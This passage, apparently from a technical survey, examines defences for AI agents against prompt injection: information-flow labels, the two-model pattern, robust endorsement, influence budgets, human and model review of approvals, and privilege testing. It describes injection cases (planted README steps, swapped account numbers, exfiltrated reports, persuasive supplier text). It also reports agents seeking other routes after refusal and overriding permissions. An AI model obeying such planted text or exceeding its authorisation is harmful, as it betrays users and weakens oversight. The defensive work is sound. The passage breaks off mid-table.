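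CaMeL turns the planner's work into a program:

1. The planner translates the user's request into code before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter runs the code. If it needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, it asks the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, though they aren't Hardy's kind.
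4. Before each tool call, a short Python function written for that tool checks the records of the arguments.

The planner has finished its code before anything untrusted arrives, so planted text can't add a tool call. The checks in the last step deal with planted values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says, for example, that they can stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an unauthorised address, even if the quarantined model took that address from planted text. But the paper also says that the two-model pattern can't handle a task whose steps are in untrusted data.

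FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible because it lets the planner choose each step as it goes and hide only the results that would lower its trust level. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The planner calls the email tool, and the harness stores the untrusted emails in a variable. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable and gets back the name of a second variable, which holds the summary. It then calls the sending tool with that name and the manager's address, which came from the user. The harness fills in the text after checking that either the decision to send came from a trusted context or the manager may read everything in the message.

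If the planner can't continue without seeing a variable, it can open it, but its level then drops and the harness may refuse its later calls. How often that happens depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turn out to be. If *T*(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are *d*, then

⋂ *T*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

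where the intersection runs over all possible data. Upvoting a particular forum post is data-independent. Completing today's items in a to-do list isn't, because the items determine the actions. Most coding falls into the second group, since nobody can repair a failing build without finding out why it fails.

With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It finished 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks when using GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, hiding text did not stop every attack, and it led FIDES to finish 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the basic agent.

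In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues. If a stranger's issue leads the agent to try to overwrite a file, the harness refuses the call or asks a person. By default, the harness hides untrusted results from the main model. A developer can turn that off, but then a single untrusted issue leaves the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. More worryingly, the harness trusts a tool's output if nobody has labelled it. One forgotten label on a web-search tool would give a stranger's text the highest trust level. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

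Even with every label in place, the two-model split by itself protects only the choice of tool calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the planner has the quarantined model draft a reply to an email. Planted text leads the quarantined model to copy private notes into the draft, and the agent sends it as planned. The attacker didn't need to add a tool call because the plan already included one to send the reply.

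### Labels for shell commands and whole plans

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, which are hard to label since a command to run tests, say, doesn't list the files the tests will open. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, records every file it opens and every server it contacts, and gives the command the lowest trust level among those files, those servers and the agent's own context. The system holds file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the command's level is high enough for every file it changed. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject all the changes together. It checks network requests before sending them because they can't be undone.

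Flowsh stores each file's label with the file, so a downloaded script can't be mistaken for the developer's own work in a later session. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Flowsh resembles LOMAC. But LOMAC lowered a process's level permanently, whereas an agent using Flowsh can run a low-level command and keep its own level, as long as it doesn't read the output.

They tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks, running each three times. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything a model produces once planted text reaches it. For the table's columns with approvals, they assumed a perfect reviewer, who rejects every action that an attack has influenced and accepts everything else.

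| Defence | Tasks finished with approvals | Approvals per finished task | Tasks finished without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Ordinary sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

The third row shows label creep in practice. That agent had to treat all shell output as untrusted and ask about every command. Flowsh recovers much of the loss by tracking what each command used, but its labeling is still conservative. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it gives everything from GitHub the same label, whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it.

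Without approvals, Flowsh finished all 18 runs that needed only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Among those 33, it finished all 6 that involved no private data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. In most of the failures, Flowsh blocked a network request that might have leaked something or a tool call that needed approval. The untrusted label alone was therefore less of an obstacle than it appears from the total of 12 in 33, at least in tasks where the agent could write its results to an ordinary working folder.

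SPA is closer to CaMeL. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, have the planner write a complete plan before any tool runs, in a small language with only six kinds of step. A program then works out the level of every value in the plan. For a step that uses values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, inside a branch whose condition has level *b*, the level is

min(*b*, *i*(*x*₁), …, *i*(*x*ₙ)).

If a step's level is below the level its tool requires, SPA rejects the whole plan, and the planner gets no second attempt. Including *b* deals with Denning's implicit flows. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example where the plan sends the number 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are constants from a trusted plan, so a monitor that checks only the arguments detects nothing untrusted, even though untrusted text determined which one was sent.

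SPA also keeps results for later requests. The planner gets a description of each stored result but not its contents, and the result keeps its label. Suppose an agent fetches an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number came from the invoice, so SPA refuses to pass it to a payment tool that requires trusted input, even if the invoice is genuine.

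Girrens and Wang measured how much this strictness costs, using a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. Their second benchmark splits AgentDojo's tasks into several requests:

| Benchmark | Attacks, plan only | Attacks, plan and label checks | Tasks finished, plan only | Tasks finished, plan and label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

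Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo. Adding label checks stopped four more out of 949 and reduced the number of finished tasks by almost half. AgentDojo is a limited test of label checks, because it mostly plants instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores, while label checks are mainly for planted values such as a false account number. Girrens and Wang also say that their tests barely cover attacks that stay in storage until a later request.

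### When the user says to follow the README

All these designs accept instructions only from the user. But a developer can tell the agent to "follow the steps in this README", which makes the README a legitimate source of instructions even though a stranger wrote it. The README's trust label hasn't changed and no attacker is involved, yet an agent that ignores the README fails at its task.

Outside text routinely changes what an agent does. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is outside text. In one of their examples, a user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. They compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs.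 In their view, a useful change of plan differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes.

Kim, Choi and Lee considered the README case. In Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), their version of the two-model pattern, the planner can have the quarantined model extract the installation steps as instructions. PFI then pauses, shows the user the steps and their source, and lets the user decide whether to trust them. If the user agrees, the steps enter the planner's context as trusted text.

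No attack succeeded against PFI in the researchers' tests. With GPT-4o, PFI finished 61.9 per cent of AgentDojo tasks while resisting the attacks, compared with 12.4 per cent for an unprotected agent. It raised 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if the user had to approve every tool call. But the researchers counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI warned the user, because the user might then refuse. The developer in the example may well have asked the agent to follow the README to avoid reading it. Kim and colleagues' Flowsh paper cites Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

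A safer answer is to delegate only part of the user's authority. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. Steps from the recipe then count as authorised, but only within the scope that the user delegated. If *P* is everything the agent may do for the developer and *S* is the scope delegated to the README, the agent may carry out a step *a* from the README only if

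*a* ∈ *S* ∩ *P*.

For the coding agent, a reasonable scope might be to install packages from the company's registry, edit the workspace, and run the project's scripts in a sandbox, all for this task only. The README could then ask for the following:

| Step in the README | Within the scope? | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Install a package from the company's registry | Yes | The package may be malicious, or an old version with known flaws |
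| Install a package from another registry | No | Nothing, if the harness checks the address |
| Run the project's setup script | Yes, in the sandbox | The script can change any file in the workspace |
| Edit the build script | Yes | The build system will run the new version later |
| Save advice in the agent's notes | No | Nothing, if the notes are outside the workspace |
| Add a permission rule | No | Nothing, if the settings are locked |

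In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents installed software from untrusted sources, and the scope would have stopped many of those installations. It wouldn't stop a bad package from a permitted source. It also can't stop an edit to the build script if repairing that script is part of the job, so the deployment key still needs separate protection.

Somebody also has to write the scope, and Christodorescu and colleagues show how quickly the scope a task needs can change. A request to comment on issue 745 requires permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user's next message asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. By then it may have read a stranger's text, so the harness can't safely let it work out its own new permissions. Starting again with an empty context is safe, but the agent loses everything it has learned.

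### Swaying a choice without giving an order

Suppose the developer's company asks an agent to choose among three suppliers of build servers. One supplier says on its website that leading engineers consider its service the best in the field. The agent picks that supplier and places the order. The page contains no instruction, the company asked for a purchase, and all three suppliers are acceptable, so a check on the tool call and its arguments would find nothing wrong.

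Qu and colleagues call protection against this judgement integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. The decision should then stay the same:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Their own example is an agent that reviews research papers and gives a better score to a paper that praises itself.

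The two-model pattern doesn't help much here. The harness can force the quarantined model to answer with one of three names, which leaves no room for a command, but the boast can still determine which name comes back. Restricting an answer to a few options protects secrets better than decisions, because one bit reveals little of a long document but is enough to accept or reject a supplier. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that most systems for controlling information flow tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run.

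Labels still mark the decision as untrusted. SPA would give the order the same trust level as the web pages and block it if the purchasing tool required trusted input. But it would do this even if nobody had tried to influence the choice, because the task was to read suppliers' pages. Qu and colleagues write that the untrusted data "is the evidence on which the judgment depends".

They rated eleven defences on this property. Six, including CaMeL, don't address an agent's judgement at all, and the other five protect it only partially, mostly by detecting planted instructions or cleaning up suspicious content. An ordinary boast may pass through such a filter because it isn't an instruction and boasts are common on websites. Training can make models harder to sway, but it offers no guarantee.

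The definition is itself hard to apply because it depends on knowing which additions are irrelevant. Empty praise is clearly irrelevant. A false delivery time is harder to classify because it doesn't change which supplier is best, but it would mislead even a perfect reasoner whose only source was the supplier's page. A genuine customer's complaint is relevant, but a competitor's forged complaint may look exactly the same.

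A company can still limit the damage by restricting the agent to suppliers that a person has vetted and capping the price, so that even a badly influenced choice is tolerable. It can also have the quarantined model extract only prices and delivery times, and let ordinary code rank the suppliers. Praise then can't affect the result, but a supplier can still lie about delivery, and the code ignores any factor that nobody thought to include.

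### A meeting but not a payment

Trust levels also put authority in a single order, so that anyone trusted with a serious matter is trusted with lesser ones too. This doesn't fit an office, where the company's accountant might be allowed to approve a payment but not to rearrange meetings for the developer's team. A colleague might be allowed to schedule those meetings without having the authority to approve payments.

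No single ladder can express this. Let *i*(*c*) and *i*(*a*) be the levels of messages from the colleague and the accountant, and let *r*(*m*) and *r*(*p*) be the levels that a meeting and a payment require. The four rules together demand

*r*(*m*) ≤ *i*(*c*) < *r*(*p*) ≤ *i*(*a*) < *r*(*m*),

which would make *r*(*m*) smaller than itself. Adding more levels doesn't help.

The solution is to label text with its sources and list what each source may decide. If *A*(*s*) is the set of purposes for which source *s* has authority, text that several sources have shaped has authority only for the purposes they share:

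*A*(text) = ⋂ *A*(*s*), over every source *s* of the text.

Such sets still form a lattice, so Denning's mathematics still applies and only the single ranking fails. Several current systems could support labels like these. CaMeL records the source of every value, PFI records details such as a file's owner, and Flowsh lets users replace its standard labels with their own, as long as they define how two labels combine.

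But label creep returns in a new form. If an agent summarises the colleague's message and the accountant's together, the summary can authorise neither a meeting nor a payment. The harness has to keep the two messages separate from the start, and also the individual fields within them. For example, an invoice may be good evidence of the amount due, but not of which account should receive the money. Girrens and Wang suggest that labelling each field and setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool could allow some of the tasks that SPA rejects.

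All of this means more policy to write. Ten sources and twenty purposes already require 200 decisions, even without limits such as "only meetings for this project", and each rule could contain a mistake. Girrens and Wang observe that CaMeL's detailed policies can express things that a simple comparison of levels can't, but that its security then depends on someone having written each tool's policy correctly. Qu and colleagues think writing policies by hand for every tool becomes impractical when users install many tools from strangers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats turning a request in ordinary language into a precise policy as another unsolved problem.

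### Engineering costs or a limit of labels

Optimists regard all this as the ordinary cost of building something secure, and they can point to falling costs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier studies made labels look worse than they are. Those studies compared a labelled agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that, in real use, would keep stopping for approval. When Kolluri and colleagues counted only the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish safely without asking anyone, the order reversed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

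| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels on the whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own system, enforces the same policies as FIDES but tells the planner what they are, so the planner can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. The improvement came entirely from better planning. On another benchmark, where the tasks were to comment on posts or upvote them, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Two general rules covered both benchmarks: consequential actions need a trusted context, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

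Sceptics reply that a trust label records where a sentence came from, but the danger often depends on what the sentence means. The same line in a README can be an instruction, a piece of evidence or a sales pitch, depending on what the developer asked for. Only a language model or a person can tell these apart, but attackers can mislead language models, and people approve most of what they see. Girrens and Wang, who built a label system, call the trade-off between security and usefulness inherent to strong integrity enforcement. Garby and colleagues add that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations most closely.

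In the Flowsh results, successful runs with untrusted data rose from 12 to 27 out of 33 when a perfect reviewer was available. The labels reduced the reviewer's work to about one question per finished task, which is an engineering success. But the labels couldn't supply the answers, so the reviewer still had to get them right. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps real users decide better.

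Optimists are probably right about tasks whose steps follow from the user's request, where better planning and finer trust labels keep reducing the usefulness lost to security restrictions. The sceptics' argument is stronger wherever untrusted text supplies the reason for an action. A harness can prevent a README from changing the permission settings, but nobody can tell from a trust label whether the package the README recommends is good.

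## Accepting untrusted information by controlled exception

A developer may need a package that is recommended in a stranger's README and named nowhere else. To install it, the agent has to take the name from that untrusted text. A harness that never allows this blocks useful installations along with malicious ones, so every usable system needs endorsement, a deliberate and limited decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for a stated purpose. Clark and Wilson's certified procedures endorse input when they turn it from unprotected data into valid data.

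Each endorsement is also a permitted rise in trust. Biba's proof about chains depends on the integrity level never rising, so when a harness raises a package name from level 1 to level 2, the proof covers only the parts of the chain before and after that step. A stranger who can get a bad value through the endorsement doesn't need to defeat any other part of the system.

### The robustness condition

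Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced the idea of robustness in 2001 for declassification, in which a program deliberately releases secret information. A release is robust if an attacker can't affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything. The idea also applies to endorsement, as Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, showed. In their small programming language, "endorse" returns a value unchanged but with a higher integrity level. One of their examples of misuse comes down to this:

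if *x* then *y* := endorse(*z*)

The attacker controls both *x* and *z*, and so decides both what *z* is and whether the program endorses it. The researchers' checker rejects this program before it runs, because the decision to endorse must depend only on trusted data.

For an agent, the condition is that whoever supplies a value must not influence whether the harness checks it, or what the harness checks it against. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, extend this to the checking procedure itself. If *v* is the untrusted value and *t* is the trusted information, the harness works out a set *E*(*t*) of acceptable values and endorses *v* only if

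*v* ∈ *E*(*t*).

Because *E* doesn't depend on *v*, a stranger can make the check fail but can't get an unacceptable value through it. Suppose a stranger's invoice includes a bank account and a web address for confirming it. Checking the account against the company's own supplier records keeps *E* independent of *v*, but checking it at that address doesn't, because the stranger supplied both the account and the evidence for it.

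Having a second model judge whether a value looks right also breaks the condition, because the model has to read the value, and the value can contain an argument for its own approval. Seip and colleagues give the example of a package name long enough to include a reassuring sentence. Even a short value can mislead a capable model. In their trial of ten difficult tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a confidential sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks, but checking the address against the contact book would have caught the false one regardless of the model.

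A second model can still help if it never sees the untrusted value. The harness can give it the developer's request and ask which package fits, then use ordinary code to compare the answer with the name in the README. A model that has read untrusted text can also safely have a veto if it can only withdraw trust, because the worst that planted text can then do is prevent the veto.

Robustness alone doesn't make the accepted value a good one. Myers and colleagues treat an endorsement as a statement that security doesn't depend on which value arrives. In their example, a business sells information and lets an untrusted customer choose between two confidential items. The business doesn't mind which the customer picks, as long as the customer pays. The same test for an agent is whether it would be tolerable for an attacker to choose freely among all the values that pass.

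*Security-Typed Languages* (Eilers, Matache and Rehman, 2019), a set of notes on a lecture by Myers, describes a later companion condition called transparent endorsement, which forbids endorsing a value that its supplier couldn't read. Without this condition, an attacker who can't read a password may still get the password into the place where a login program expects a guess.

### A check for each kind of value

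Seip and colleagues built robust endorsement into SA-CUA, an agent that works a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It uses the two-model pattern, in which the planner gets a screenshot and a quarantined model reads the full screen. The harness blacks out all untrusted content in the planner's screenshot. To get a hidden value, the planner must name its type, such as a date, a version number, a package name, an email address or a choice from a list the planner wrote. The harness rejects answers that don't fit the type. It never accepts free text, and it rejects yes-or-no answers because they are hard to verify.

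A type isn't enough by itself, since an impostor's email address is still an email address. The harness therefore compares the value with something the author of the page doesn't control:

| Value on the screen | What the harness can check it against |
|---|---|
| A system package | The Ubuntu archive, where only trusted maintainers can add names |
| A Python package that the user described by its function | A few names the planner already knew, or a model's answer from memory |
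| A version of the program Node.js | The format of a version number and the official list of releases |
| A colleague's username | The user's contact book |
| A code repository that the user described | A new search that uses words from the user's request |

Anyone can add a name to PyPI, the main index of Python packages, so a name's presence there proves little. SA-CUA therefore requires a second check for any name it finds there.

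Shell commands need more work because a single line can do several things. The harness splits a command into parts, checks each value separately, and rebuilds the command from the approved parts. In one test, planted text told the agent to stop the computer's printing service before copying a repository. SA-CUA could approve the copying because a separate search led to the same repository. It refused to stop the service because the planner had said it needed only to download and write files.

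Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer use. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B, where an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs:

| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted extra steps: successful attacks | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted extra steps: tasks finished | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
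| Swapped values: successful attacks | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped values: tasks finished | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Desktop tasks without an attack: tasks finished | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks without an attack: tasks finished | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

Endorsement made the two-model pattern far more useful without letting an attack through. However, SA-CUA finished only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because some tasks depend on claims that nothing can confirm. For example, a user may ask for a laptop with a certain feature when only the seller's page mentions that feature. SA-CUA also sends back requests such as "follow the instructions on screen", which leave it nothing trusted to check against, and it would probably do the same with "follow this README".

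The researchers also tested the system without the endorsement checks or the ban on clicking in hidden regions, and let the planner read typed answers directly. Only 3.8 per cent of the value swaps and 1.5 per cent of the planted steps succeeded in a single run. Hiding the text therefore seems to provide most of the protection, while the checks deal with the false values that still get through.

SA-CUA's guarantee depends on the sources it trusts being trustworthy. It treats GitHub as an authority on which repository fits a description, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. The planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent and cost about four times as much with cached prompts.

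### Code that endorses its own inputs

An agent that writes programs might write endorsements into them, and a stranger could try to get it to endorse the stranger's own value. The LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, blocks the direct form of this attack. It gives running code the level of the least trusted data that led to it. If code at level *i*(*p*) tries to raise a value to level *ℓ*, the result gets the level

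min(*i*(*p*), *ℓ*).

Suppose a model reads a level-1 README and writes a program that endorses a registry address to level 2. The program runs at level 1 because it was built from untrusted data, so it can't raise the address above level 1. The same endorsement would work in a program that the model wrote from the developer's request alone. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malicious code.

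The protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already raised the trust level of the stranger's text. Suppose the developer approves the README's setup steps, the harness raises them to level 2, and a model then writes a program from them. The program runs at level 2, so the developer's one approval lets every endorsement in the program take effect, including one for an address on a web page the developer has never seen.

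To stop such chains, Garby and colleagues propose permanently marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse any value already marked. Programs written by the model would have to use this guarded form of endorsement. The researchers show how to build it without changing the language, but they don't yet have a precise general statement of what it guarantees.

They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list. With *n* values on the list, each endorsement lets through at most log₂ *n* bits of a stranger's influence, where one bit is a choice between two options. This version works for an email's category but not for an account number, which has far too many possible values to list. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the reason for accepting the account number is the user's decision to rely on that file, and the mathematics can't establish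 whether that decision was wise.

The researchers' banking agent, which endorses such values, resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In runs without an attack, removing endorsement reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. With so few tasks, those drops could be due to chance.

### Trident's budgets

Even when each answer must come from a short list, a document's author can use it to steer the agent a little, and this influence adds up if the agent asks enough questions about the same document. *Trident* (2026) presents a system that measures and limits this influence.

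Trident adds a third model to the two-model pattern. This model writes the policy for the task from trusted information. The planner may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the answer comes from a fixed, finite set. An answer with *n* possible values uses log₂ *n* bits of an influence budget, β, that an administrator sets before the task. Signals such as whether a query failed each use one bit of a feedback budget, σ. Other values, such as account numbers and drafted emails, stay sealed, as ELBA's answers do.

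If a question has eight possible answers, one answer passes at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Ten such answers pass 30 bits, and

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824,

so the document's author could select among about a billion outcomes. If the planner also learns whether each query succeeded, that can add ten bits of feedback and bring the total to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

If the user's input and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. When both budgets, β and σ, are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean.

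A budget limits the number of outcomes but not how bad they are. One bit is enough to choose between paying an invoice and deleting a folder, if the policy allows both. Sealed values don't count against the budget, so an invoice can set the amount of a payment, and Trident's policy needs a separate cap on that amount. The budget also doesn't help if an answer is false.

A typical run on the researchers' own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback. The upper figures total 36 bits, which allows about 69 billion possible sequences, so a limit that high would rule out little. The researchers had set the budgets too high to stop any run, so the protection came from the sealed text, the policy and the user's approvals. They estimated that, with GPT-4.1 and every approval granted, capping each budget at 32 bits would reduce successful attacks from 4.1 to 3.1 per cent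 and tasks finished under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 per cent.

Budgets are easier to justify when the questions are few and every possible answer is tolerable. In one of the paper's examples, a manager forwards a caterer's email and asks the agent to deal with it. The planner asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The answers have six possible combinations, so they use 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits of the budget. The account number comes from the company's record for that supplier, so no answer can direct the money to a stranger's account.

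### What a person needs to see

Trident asks the user to approve calls that go beyond the task's policy but stay within the administrator's. This approval is also endorsement, so the robustness condition applies to it. If the agent has read the README and then writes the explanation in the approval prompt, the developer may approve the call for reasons that came from the README's author.

The prompt should contain facts that the harness has established itself:

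- **The exact call.** It should include the final value of every argument, and the harness has to run that call and no other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.
- **Where each value came from.** The same paper points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A payment can look normal until the user learns that the account number came from a stranger's email.
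- **The effect.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for running a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.
- **Whether the user can undo it.** *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing this in the prompt, because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks.
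- **How long the approval lasts.** In Trident, it covers one call, and the harness asks again if the agent proposes the same call later.

When a user refuses an action, agents often look for another route, so *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user who won't let an agent read a password file may also want to forbid anything that requires the password.

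### How carefully people read prompts

People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so harness makers shouldn't assume that it means growing trust.

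A controlled study by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command partway through a coding session. According to the software blog Hyrax, only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) caught it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. People may well read a plan more carefully than a command, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

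Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

These findings matter for any defence that relies on the user's approval. On its own benchmark, Trident let no attack through when the tests assumed the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the tests granted every request, 3.4 to 4.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. A user who caught only 13.6 per cent of the bad requests would do little better than one who approved everything. But Trident asked only about once per attacked run, and people might read one prompt more carefully than fifty.

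### Handing the decision to a reviewing model

In Anthropic's study, auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode as a response to approval fatigue. For long sessions with many routine commands, the evidence favours the model over a tired person.

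The model does worse in other tests. On real cases of overeager behaviour, it missed 17 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, according to Anthropic figures in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions. Many got through as file edits that the reviewing model never checked.

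These results are compatible because a reviewing model can often recognise a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant to allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the model may permit risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or the model lacks context. A person with the right information can help most in these cases.

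A reviewing model also breaks the robustness condition if its approval is enough to let a call run, because a stranger's text may have shaped the call that the model reads. The harness can avoid this by using fixed rules to decide which calls are permissible and giving the model only a veto over those calls. The agent loses some flexibility, since the model can't make an exception for a harmless call that the rules didn't anticipate.

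### Choosing the kind of exception

A company can choose an exception for each kind of value that an agent might take from untrusted text:

1. **Assume that a stranger picks the value.** Work out the worst that could happen, including what later steps might do with the value.
2. **Accept a typed value if every value of that type is tolerable.** Keep the set of options small, and add up the bits if the agent will ask repeatedly.
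3. **Use a trusted list if only some values are tolerable.** The list's owner must be independent of whoever supplied the value. Choose the list from the user's request, and require an exact match.
4. **Ask a person if no such list exists.** This makes sense only if the person has independent information and the company can afford a mistake. The approval should cover one exact call.
5. **Refuse in every other case.** Tell the user what evidence is missing, so that they can supply it or change the request.

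For the coding agent and its README, the choices might look like this:

| What the README supplies | What a stranger could do with it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three existing test suites to run first, in a sandbox | Waste a few minutes | Typed value, at about 1.58 bits |
| The name of a package | Get malicious code installed | Lookup in the company's list of approved packages |
| The address of a new registry | Replace any package that the agent installs from it | Decision by the person who maintains the company's registries |
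| A rule that lets the agent skip approvals | Remove the agent's limits | Refusal |

The harness should record the purpose of each endorsement along with the value. Otherwise, a package name that passed the lookup for installation might later count as trusted in a decision about what to publish.

Someone also has to make these choices before the agent opens the README. If the agent picked the check afterwards, the README could influence whether its package name was compared against the approved list or sent to a developer who had already answered fifty prompts that day.

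## Testing whether an agent can raise its own level

A company can lock its agent's settings, label its sources and choose its exceptions, and still not know whether the agent can raise its own level. Someone has to check before the agent starts work, and this order makes sense:

| Work | What a clean result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structural check of write paths | The agent has no known way to change a control file, whatever the model does | Paths that nobody knew about, and flaws in the software that enforces the limits |
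| 2. Behavioural tests | The model and harness withstood these particular attempts | Attempts that the testers didn't make |
| 3. Monitoring of the configuration | So far, nobody has changed the recorded files without approval | Changes that the log doesn't cover, and damage done before anyone reacts |

The structural check comes first because good test results are hard to rely on if the agent has a way to change its own settings. A model that leaves its settings alone in a thousand test runs may still change them after an update or on a harder task.

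### Looking for write paths

The tester first confirms that no path in the merged write graph leads from the agent to a control file. The graph describes how the permissions should work, so the tester should also try the writes. Without involving a model, a short script with the agent's account and tools can try to edit each control file, create it where it's missing, replace the folder that contains it, and reach it through a symbolic link. Copilot's first guard didn't cover newly created files, and nearly all the agents that Lee and colleagues examined mishandled symbolic links.

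The tester also has to check where each rule came from. Mellafe Zuvic bans policy that comes from model output, so a spending limit that a person typed would pass, but the same limit would fail if a script the agent wrote regenerated it every night.

Passing this check is strong evidence that an agent can't raise its own privilege, because the result holds whether the agent has been misled by planted text or is just taking a shortcut to finish sooner. It is weaker evidence about trust levels, because an agent that can't write to any control file can still treat a README as the developer's instructions for the rest of the session.

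### A checklist for behavioural tests

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, describe a system that generates attacks on agents, along with the files and web pages needed to run them. It is designed for agents like OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps instructions, memories and skills between sessions. Three of its nine risk categories concern an agent's own level:

| Category | What the agent does | What to inspect after a test |
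|---|---|---|
| Privilege override | Exceeds the user's authorisation by granting permissions, using a more privileged account, bypassing consent or weakening a protection | Permission rules, security settings and the accounts it used |
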